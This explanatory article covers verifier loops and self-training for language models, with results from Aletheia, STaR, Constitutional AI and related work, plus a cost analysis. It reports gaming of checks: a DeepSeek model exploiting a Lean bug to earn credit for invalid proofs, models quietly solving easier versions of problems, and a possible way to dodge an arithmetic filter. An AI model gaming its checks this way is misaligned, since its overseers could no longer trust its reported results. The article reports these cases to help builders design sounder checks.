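Google DeepMind took this kind of loop from competitions into research with Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel. Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which call a Gemini model. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows that the verifier can accept a solution, send it to the reviser for minor fixes, or send the problem back to the generator for a new start. If no solution passes before the loop reaches its limit, Aletheia reports that it has none.

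Being able to restart instead of repairing a draft is useful because a reviser can waste many rounds on an approach that cannot work. Restarting may also keep the model from copying a failed draft, which models often did in the exact-feedback experiments.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) separated verification from writing because a model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing if it saw the final solution without the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that the model may overlook these flaws because training encourages it to guess or bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning acts as misleading evidence for its own conclusion. DeepSeek addressed the same overconfidence by changing the reward, whereas Google changed what the verifier sees, an approach also available to builders who can't train a model.

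On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 olympiad-style problems, human graders gave Aletheia a score of 95.1%. DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 61.9%, and the version of Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO had scored 65.7%. However, most of the improvement came from a better model. The January 2026 version of Deep Think scored up to about 90% without Aletheia's loop, so the loop added roughly five points. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46% and Deep Think at most about 38%. Aletheia outscored even Deep Think runs that used more computation, although the amount Aletheia used was hard to control precisely.

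Aletheia can also return no answer. It answered fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. A researcher who has to check every answer may prefer this to a system that answers everything and is usually wrong.

Aletheia also searches the web, since research proofs often rely on published results. Feng and colleagues found that training the model to use search greatly reduced how often it cited invented papers. The remaining errors were harder to spot. In one case, the model cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. Access to Python helped only slightly with calculations, probably because the model already made few calculation errors.

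Aletheia's best result was a solution to a research problem about constants called eigenweights, which arise in arithmetic geometry. The system found all the mathematics without human help, and a mathematician wrote the paper. Such successes were rare, and on most of the research problems the team tried, the system made no progress by itself.

### Ten questions from unpublished research

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released FirstProof, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published. They gave everyone about a week before releasing the solutions. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent with different Gemini models. Nobody intervened while either version worked. Afterwards, the team asked mathematicians to judge the answers:

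| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Google reported solving six of ten problems, counting the better answer to each. Version A alone solved four and version B alone solved five. The team acknowledges that it used its own expertise to choose a preferred answer for each problem. Someone without that expertise would have had no easy way to tell which of the two answers to problem 7 was right.

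Google also recruited the experts, some of whom had ties to the company. The organisers of FirstProof did not grade this first set of problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes it as an informal experiment that helped them design a formal benchmark. An internal OpenAI model solved about five of the same ten problems, according to expert reviews reported in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

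The flawed answer to problem 7 shows the kind of error a good verifier can miss. The proof relied on the claim that the Euler characteristic of a space, a whole number, must be even if the space has a certain kind of symmetry. That claim assumes the space is finite in a suitable sense, and the answer never justified this assumption. Aletheia's verifier accepted the proof. In a final check, Gemini 3 Deep Think rated it fixable and revised it, but left the fatal error in place.

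A critic from another company might not have solved this problem. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 also struggled to state exactly what was wrong. Counterexamples were hard to find online, and an unrelated assumption in the proof could easily distract the model. A critic with different training helps only if it can correctly handle the mathematics that the generator got wrong.

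Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as the largest runs the team had seen before, partly because the verifier rejected so many attempts. Repeated attempts can lead to a correct answer, as they did for version B, but a loop that continues until the verifier accepts something also creates more chances for it to accept a faulty proof.

### From 700 open problems to four new solutions

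A larger test in December 2025 used an earlier and weaker Gemini model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* updated the count of new solutions shortly afterwards.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
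| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

The verifier saved a lot of work by ruling out 488 problems. But of the 200 accepted answers that could be clearly judged, 137 (more than two-thirds) were fundamentally flawed. When correct answers are rare, a verifier can reject most bad answers and still accept more bad ones than good ones.

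Another 50 answers were valid proofs that answered the wrong question. In some cases the problem statement contained a mistake, and in others Aletheia interpreted a technical term in a way that made the problem easier. *QED* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another proof-writing system, where models added an assumption or proved only a special case. A verifier that checks only the logic can approve such a proof. *QED* also reports that a single checker often missed important faults when it had to examine the problem statement, citations, logic and individual steps together. A builder could add a separate check that compares the statement being proved with the original problem before anyone reads the proof.

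Nine of the 13 useful answers were to problems that turned out to have solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these solutions itself, and people later found the other four. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five before the first paper appeared, and then to four. None of the four was substantial enough for its own research paper, although one led to a more general result that was.

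Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the proofs. The loop produced answers faster than people could establish whether they were worth having, and a better proof verifier would not have shortened either task.

Deep Think later solved 8 of the 13 problems without Aletheia's loop, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. This supports separating the roles, but the comparison favours Aletheia because it had already solved all 13. A fairer test would have run Deep Think on all 700 problems.

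### What a formal proof checker changes

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof and returns an error message, which a generator can use as criticism. Confident or plausible wording does not affect the result. One successful check replaces DeepSeek's 64 assessments, and a loop can make thousands of attempts without accepting a false proof by chance.

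Erdős problem 728 illustrates the benefits and limits of checking proofs in Lean. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalized it in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the known literature. The Lean proof gave strong assurance that the result was correct, but it was difficult to read, so a mathematician wrote a readable version with help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is important. In November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* described the problem as minor and solvable with known methods.

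Even a formal checker can have loopholes. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and normally reports that the proof is incomplete, but under certain conditions Lean 4.9.0 failed to report it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how an earlier DeepSeek model exploited this bug during training to get credit for invalid proofs. The remedy is to audit finished proofs with Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step, instead of trusting a report that the file compiled.

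A more common problem is a formal statement that differs from what its author meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with subtraction can have an unexpected meaning. If Aletheia had written its Erdős answers in Lean, the checker would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs. But the 50 valid answers to the wrong questions could still have passed, and if they had, they would have made up 79% of the 63 accepted answers.

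A formal proof also needs formal versions of the earlier results it relies on. At the start of 2026, only a tiny share of research mathematics had been written in Lean. The share is probably higher now, but informal checking remains common. *Turing Agent* (November 2026) describes two recent research agents, Danus and Ansatz, that accept intermediate claims after a language model has reviewed them.

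Outside mathematics, the main obstacle is stating the goal. A programmer can state precisely what a function that adds whole numbers should return, but a useful product feature is much harder to specify because the developer may not know exactly what users need until the users try it. People can disagree about what counts as success for an essay or a research proposal even after reading the finished work.

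## Training a model on its own selected output

Criticising and revising an answer leaves the model as it was, so the next question needs the same work again. DeepSeek's mathematics project also changed the model's weights, and most methods that do this share a simple loop:

1. The model writes one or more answers to each question in a training set.
2. A verifier selects the answers worth keeping.
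3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those.
4. The new model answers the questions again, and the loop repeats.

After a successful round of training, the model may solve problems on its first attempt that used to take it several. The results depend heavily on how the loop selects answers. The best-known early designs selected them using an answer key, a list of written principles, or the model's own grades.

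### Keeping the reasoning that reached the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach a model to reason step by step without paying people to write thousands of examples. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every training question. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and used the resulting model to write the reasoning for the next round.

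This loop produces no training examples from questions the model gets wrong, so STaR gives the model those questions again with the correct answer as a hint. For example, a model asked where you put your grapes just before checking out can more easily explain the answer if the prompt includes "grocery cart". STaR then deletes the hint and trains the model on the explanation as if it had been produced without the hint.

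| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA, % | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger than the model trained with STaR, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. The STaR scores are slightly inflated because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until performance levelled off and reported the best results. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they produced usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions.

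The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. On a question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five, whatever argument comes before it. Some of the reasoning that passed only stated that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option had it. Sampling with more randomness produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and training on them made the models worse. The model must also solve some problems correctly before the loop can begin. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, could not start the loop even on addition.

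### Training on revised answers

No answer key exists for whether a reply is harmful, so Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten written principles instead in *Constitutional AI*. They started with an Anthropic model that people had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When one prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. When asked to identify anything harmful in its reply, it wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Its revised reply advised against the idea for those reasons.

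The researchers repeated the critique and revision several times, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a model on the final revisions without the critiques, so the new model could give the better reply in a single call.

A second stage used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better followed a principle. A preference model trained on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness supplied the reward.

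Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human judgments of harm, and it was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. But the comparison also reflects a change in the rating criteria. Raters in the earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid evasiveness, so they told the new raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

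### A model that grades itself

Constitutional AI's preference model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a fixed judge limits the model that learns from it, and made one model do both jobs so that the judge could improve too. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then had four steps:

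1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four replies to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every reply out of five, three times, and the loop averages the grades.
4. The best and worst replies form a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other.

| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
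|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, % | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings of two replies, % | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average length of reply (first model = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The model became a better judge without any new examples of grading. This could make later rounds more productive, but the second round gained no more than the first: the win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second. GPT-4 decided the winners, and judges often rate longer replies more highly, which makes the comparison less reliable. The researchers also compared replies to 50 prompts themselves and preferred the later models, though people can favour longer replies too.

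The model's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training prompts that had little to do with such problems. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of reasoning instead of whole answers.

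### What a round can gain

The generation-verification gap gives a formal account of why such a loop works and when it stops. Let f(y|x) be the model's chance of giving answer y to question x. In Song and colleagues' notation, selection changes these chances to

$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x,y))$$

where û<sub>g</sub> is the verifier's score and w turns it into a weight. A loop that keeps or discards whole answers, like STaR, gives them weights of 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the old model corresponds to a weight of exp(û<sub>g</sub>/β), so that a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. The gap is the resulting rise in average quality, J.

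The next model, f<sub>t+1</sub>, learns to imitate the reweighted answers. If its average quality ends up within ε of theirs, then

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t,g) - \varepsilon$$

In the earlier example, a verifier that accepted three quarters of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones raised accuracy from 40% to 60%. A model that learned to write only accepted answers would start the next round at 60%. If the verifier's verdict on a given answer never changed, it would accept everything the model wrote. The gap would fall to zero with 40% of the answers still wrong, and another round would leave accuracy at 60%.

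If a verifier made its mistakes at random, at the same rates, accuracy would keep rising, to 77% after the second round and 88% after the third. Real verifiers fall between these two cases, because they miss some errors every time and others only occasionally.

Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each judging its own answers. The gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. In the two smallest models, accuracy rose by more than the gap in the first round because training also taught them to put answers in the required format, so the rise in accuracy overstated the improvement in reasoning.

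Combining different methods of judging can widen the gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, the better of two methods alone gave a gap of 5.3 points, while keeping only answers that passed both gave 7.7. But there may be no gap even on a task that is easy to check in principle. On small Sudoku puzzles, only models of about 70 billion parameters gained much from judging their own solutions. Selection added 17 points to the largest Qwen-2's accuracy of 9%, and almost nothing to that of the smaller Qwen-2 models.

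### Do the rounds compound?

A loop with an exact verifier avoids many of these errors, so it gives a cleaner test of whether self-training can build on its own gains. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, built such a loop around Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The loop used no stronger model, so any new ability would have to come from the loop itself.

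Each task was to work out a short text-transforming program from two examples of its input and output. One example might show "Ada Lovelace" becoming "Lovelace, A." A computer could easily create tasks by choosing a random program and running it on made-up names, dates and email addresses. An interpreter could then check any answer exactly, with almost no computation. The loop kept the model's programs that also worked on hidden examples and trained the next model on them.

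Strozzi tested each model on 200 easy tasks, whose programs had up to three parts, and 200 hard ones with up to four, which was more than any training task had. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts worked. The table shows average gains, in percentage points, over four independent training runs:

| Round | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Second | 1.9 | 2.8 |

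Repeating the training mattered. In the first run, the gain on hard tasks appeared to grow from 3.2 points to 3.9 when averaged over six ways of splitting the examples. In the later comparison, none of the four runs showed this growth. Still, two rounds are weak evidence of what a tenth would do, and gains can shrink simply because fewer solvable tasks remain.

Giving the models more attempts provided stronger evidence. These are the percentages solved in one of the runs:

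| Attempts | Easy, original | Easy, trained | Hard, original | Hard, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| 64 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The trained model did better than the original at 8 attempts but worse at 64. The original's lead at 64 held in all four runs, on both sets of tasks.

Suppose that, before training, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 3%. Training raises the success rate on A to 50% but lowers it on B to 0.5%, because most of the correct answers in the training data resemble the solution to A.

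| Chance of at least one success | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| A, 8 attempts | 57% | Over 99% |
| B, 8 attempts | 22% | 4% |
| Average, 8 attempts | 39% | 52% |
| A, 64 attempts | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| B, 64 attempts | 86% | 27% |
| Average, 64 attempts | 93% | 64% |

With few attempts, the trained model scores higher because it has improved on A. With many, both models solve A, and the trained model scores lower because it has become worse at B. Training has amplified an existing ability by making the model produce a solution more often that it could already find. If training had mainly enabled the model to solve new problems, the trained model should have stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

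Judging by the totals alone, the trained model could still have solved a few tasks that the original never solved, while failing a larger number that the original did solve. Comparing the two models task by task, with enough attempts on each, would show whether this happened.

Strozzi also trained a critic to choose among the programs that fitted the visible examples. It raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 percentage points compared with a simple selection method, and the whole gain came from tasks where the candidate programs gave different outputs on the hidden examples. As the generator trained, its candidates differed less often, so the critic helped less. The gains from improving two parts of a loop therefore can't simply be added together.

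The same crossover appears in reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found it across several model families, training algorithms, and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. By contrast, training on a stronger teacher's output could introduce new ways of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem. Much of the training's effect was on formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

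### ProRL and problems at zero

ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, is the main evidence for the opposing view. According to Strozzi, the trained model outperformed the original at every number of attempts tested. It also solved problems that the original failed even with the most attempts tested, and handled graph-colouring problems larger than those in its training.

Strozzi's loop fine-tuned a model for two rounds on correct programs for one narrow kind of task, whereas ProRL used reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on varied tasks. ProRL also used a penalty to keep its model close to a reference copy, and resetting that copy let the model move further over time. Reinforcement learning can also make failed approaches less likely, which leaves more probability for alternatives, while Strozzi's loop discarded failures. Neither experiment shows which of these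 differences matters.

Strozzi doubts that a score of zero proves inability. For some types of program, the model solved no tasks in groups of three to five, but solved 5% to 38% in larger samples. Similarly, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 94% chance of failing 64 times in a row. This weakens the claim that ProRL's problems were impossible for the original model. It doesn't explain why the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts were allowed, since a limit on attempts affects both models.

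The original STaR experiments contain a similar case. GPT-J initially added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and did even worse on longer ones. Without hints, the model generally learned each length only after it had mastered the one before. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and after 16 rounds it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. Success on short sums seems to have made longer ones learnable, which is one form of compounding. But nobody sampled GPT-J thousands of times to see which sums it could already do, and its prompt contained worked examples of every length.

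In a self-training loop, the difference between a solution the model produces very rarely and one it cannot produce may matter less than it seems. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts takes too much sampling to collect for training. If training on other problems raises the rate to one in ten, the loop can collect that solution and train on it.

### Losing diversity

Training on selected output can also remove solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem in two ways and uses the rarer one 1% of the time. That method has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 sampled solutions. If it is absent, training pushes the next model further towards the common method.

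A model's coverage can shrink even as its training data becomes more varied. In Strozzi's experiment, the average number of different correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1, but the trained model solved fewer tasks within 64 attempts. Song and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in their loop, where pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suspect that the models rejected rare but correct answers.

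With a weaker verifier, the loop can eventually lose ability at every budget. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. R-Zero has no answer key and treats the most common answer as correct. These are the results on 500 mathematics problems that the loop did not train on:

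| Round | Pass@1, % | Pass@8, % | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

By the end, the model produced fewer kinds of solution and was less likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. Five other self-training methods showed the same rise, plateau and decline over 15 rounds. This resembles model collapse, the progressive decline researchers have found in models trained repeatedly on generated data.

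### Checking the reasoning too

One possible cause of decline is reasoning that reaches the right answer by accident. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a solution that calculates 9 × 5 as 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. A filter that checks only the answer would keep this solution, and the model would train on the mistake.

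Zhang's filter recalculates the arithmetic that a program can find in a solution, and requires at least 80% of it to be right. It also looks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. In the first round it rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then trained for five rounds on GSM8K under each of four rules, starting from 80.5%:

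| Solutions kept | Round 1, % | Round 3, % | Round 5, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Those that match the majority answer | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 |
| Those with the correct answer and reasoning that passed | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 |

The stricter filter did slightly worse than the answer key alone after one round and much better after five. On MATH-500, a harder test that was not part of the training, the stricter filter raised the score from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% for the answer key alone. The model's solutions to the same problem also stayed more varied with the stricter filter.

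The starting scores are probably too low, however, because this model writes long reasoning and the test cut it off after 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement under all the rules may therefore come from learning to finish within that limit. The filter could favour tidy, explicit solutions as well as correct ones. It identifies quantities by name, so it can reject a sound solution that uses "total" for two different things. Training on an equally small random sample of solutions with correct answers would have helped to separate these effects.

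A solution passes the arithmetic part of the check automatically if it contains no calculation that the program can read, so a model could in principle learn to avoid writing equations. But by the fifth round, 88% of the correct solutions under the strict filter contained at least one readable calculation, compared with 79% under the answer key.

### Training on what is new

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to tell when a loop has run out of things to learn. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers that the loop has just produced. They then measure how poorly this small model predicts the next round's data:

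$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

D<sub>t</sub> is the data from round t, and ℓ̄ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model trained on D<sub>t−1</sub>, so it is high for text that the small model predicts poorly. If C<sub>t</sub> is close to zero, the new data contains little that was not in the old data. In the R-Zero run, C<sub>t</sub> reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked.

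Their method, ATRI, uses this score in two ways. It gives more weight to questions and answers that are more surprising than the previous round's average, and it stops training when C<sub>t</sub> stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests, which was 42.6% before self-training:

| Version of the loop | Average, % |
|---|---|
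| Neither measure | 50.2 |
| Weighting only | 51.3 |
| Stopping rule only | 52.5 |
| Both | 53.6 |
| Both, then training on outside problems | 55.7 |

Stopping accounted for more of the improvement than weighting. A stopping rule prevents damage but adds nothing for the model to learn, so it doesn't raise the plateau. The last row shows that fresh data can. For that phase, Wang and colleagues chose outside problems that were new to the model and resembled the ones it was getting wrong. This worked better than choosing problems at random or by difficulty alone.

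Surprise is an imperfect measure of what a model can learn, because nonsensical questions and unusual mistakes are also hard to predict. R-Zero's other rewards filter out some of these, but when the majority answer is wrong, giving a surprising example extra weight could reinforce the error.

### From easy puzzles to harder ones

A loop that compounds should use its success on easy problems to reach harder ones. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which people are lying from what they all say. A puzzle with three people has 8 possible combinations of truth-tellers and liars, and one with eight people has 256.

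The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three people. The model judged each of its own answers several times, and they kept an answer, labeled right or wrong, only if enough verdicts agreed. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had judged right. For comparison, they also trained the model using the true solutions to verify its answers.

| Training | 2–3 people, % solved | 4–5 people, % solved | 6–8 people, % solved |
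|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One round, own verdicts | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 |
| One round, true solutions | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 |
| One round with own verdicts, then one with true solutions | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 |

The gains from self-training transferred to larger puzzles, but after three rounds the model still failed four out of five of the largest. Its unreliable verdicts explain only part of these failures, because one round with the true solutions did little better on those puzzles. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the model itself or from training on small puzzles, which give it no practice with long chains of deductions. Qi and colleagues conclude that feedback from the model can bring out abilities it already has but does not reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

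Moving straight to harder puzzles may not help a model that rarely solves them. A 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma scored 7.8% across all puzzle sizes before self-training and only 8.4% after it. The researchers suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% on this test before its verdicts contain more signal than noise. The 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8% when its training data was produced through several rounds of criticism and revision, close to the 53.6% it achieved with true solutions.

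Long problems are hard to learn for another reason, even with a perfect answer key. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that reinforcement learning on final answers works efficiently when a correct intermediate step gives a clear advantage. Suppose a problem has six steps left and the model gets each one right half the time. A correct step at this point leads to a correct final answer less than 2% of the time, so it earns barely more reward on average than a mistake. At 90% per step, it leads to a correct answer 53% of the time. Without a clear advantage, training can settle on a poor way of combining steps, and in some cases whether this happens depends on the quality of the original model.

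Builders can make harder training problems out of ones the model has already mastered. A model learns nothing more from a problem once all its attempts succeed, and such problems become more common as training continues. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combined existing problems into longer ones whose answers a program could still check. This improved reasoning in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, and gradually increasing the number of combined problems helped further.

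Another approach is to combine parts of different attempts. One attempt may begin well and then fail, while another reaches the same intermediate position by a poor route and finishes correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt as a whole, so it can't join the good beginning to the good ending. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that finds the most likely successful route to each shared position and the most likely one from there, even if they come from different attempts. The model can then train towards a complete solution that it has never produced. The method scored up to 16 points higher than the strongest alternative in tests that included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. A program can easily tell when two Sokoban attempts have reached the same position, but attempts at a written argument are harder to combine because they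 may never reach exactly the same point.

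## Adding up what a loop costs

A builder can estimate most of a loop's cost before running it by listing every call to the model, counting the tokens each call reads and writes, and multiplying by the provider's prices. The same list gives a rough idea of how long the loop will take. People's time and the wait for outside tests need separate entries, which are often the largest.

### The token bill

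Suppose a question takes 200 tokens, each draft 500 and each critique 300. The loop runs for three rounds, and both the critic and the reviser see the question and everything written so far. The instructions for each step are short enough to leave out of the count.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 200 | 500 |
| Critique 1 | 700 | 300 |
| Revision 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
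| Critique 2 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Revision 2 | 1,800 | 500 |
| Critique 3 | 2,300 | 300 |
| Revision 3 | 2,600 | 500 |
| Total | 10,100 | 2,900 |

Seven independent answers also take seven calls. They write 3,500 tokens but read only 1,400, because each call sees nothing except the question.

For R rounds, with a question of q tokens, drafts of d and critiques of c, the totals are

$$\text{written} = (R+1)\,d + R\,c$$

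$$\text{read} = (2R+1)\,q + R(R+1)\,d + R^2 c$$

The number of output tokens grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the number of input tokens grows roughly with the square, because each round adds 800 tokens to the history and every later call includes them again. Ten rounds use 8,500 output tokens and 89,200 input tokens.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, the three-round loop costs 19.7 cents and the seven answers cost 15.1 cents. The loop's budget would buy nine independent answers, so in a fair test the loop has to beat nine answers. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 per million tokens, and GPT-6 Luna at a hundredth of those prices. The loop would cost about 25 cents with Astra and a quarter of a cent with Luna. With all three models,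 the loop costs 30% more than seven answers, because writing a token costs five times as much as reading one.

### Caching or dropping the history

Caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less for it when a later call begins with exactly the same text. For Fable 5.2, storing costs $10 per million tokens and rereading costs $0.20, a fortieth of the normal price. The first call in the example is too short to cache because the minimum is 512 tokens. After that, the loop stores 2,600 tokens and rereads 7,300 from the cache, reducing the total to 14.5 cents, slightly less than the seven answers cost.

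A builder can instead drop the history, so that each call includes only the question, the current draft and any critique of it. The total number of input tokens then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Full history, cents | Full history with caching, cents | History dropped, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 48.7 | 26.9 | 29.5 |
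| 10 | 105.4 | 44.0 | 47.8 |

At these prices, caching saves only slightly more than dropping the history, so the choice should depend on which gives better revisions. A reviser may copy its failed drafts if it can see them, but without the history it may undo an earlier correction.

Caching works only if the calls begin with the same text. Self-Refine starts its feedback and revision calls with different instructions, so the critic and the reviser couldn't share a cache unless those instructions were moved to the end. A cache entry expires after five minutes without use, unless the builder pays $16 per million tokens to store it for an hour. Independent answers to a long question can also share the cached question, but only if the first response has started before the other requests are sent.

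Hidden reasoning can make these estimates far too low, because providers charge for it as output. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 through the same tests at five effort settings. The model produced 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest. If each of the seven calls in the example included 2,000 tokens of reasoning, each method would cost another 56 cents. Anthropic's recent models also keep earlier reasoning in the conversation by default. This would add 42,000 input tokens to the loop, costing another 34 cents without caching, but none to the independent answers. A few trial calls will give a better estimate than the length of the visible text.

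Some comparisons count only written tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) uses this measure because it depends least on how a model is deployed and is the most favourable to loops that run in sequence. The methods it compares rank almost the same way at commercial prices, since written tokens make up most of their cost. In long loops, written tokens make up a smaller share. Without caching, they fall from 59% of the example's cost at three rounds to 32% at ten.

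### Waiting for the next step

The calls in a revision loop must run one after another, because the critic needs a draft and the reviser needs a critique, while independent answers can be generated at the same time. Artificial Analysis measured speeds of up to 69 tokens per second for Fable 5.1, and a delay of at least 2.27 seconds before an answer begins. With those figures, the three-round loop takes about 58 seconds and seven parallel answers take about 10 seconds. The speed and delay are best cases from different effort settings, so real waits will usually be longer.

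Measured delays show the same pattern. In *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), a reflection loop's running time grew roughly in proportion to its number of calls, while a method that ran its samples in parallel stayed below 1.5 times the baseline however many samples it used. Builders can pay for some extra speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a mode up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. Even if the whole loop ran 2.5 times as fast, it would take 23 seconds, more than twice as long as the parallel answers at normal speed.

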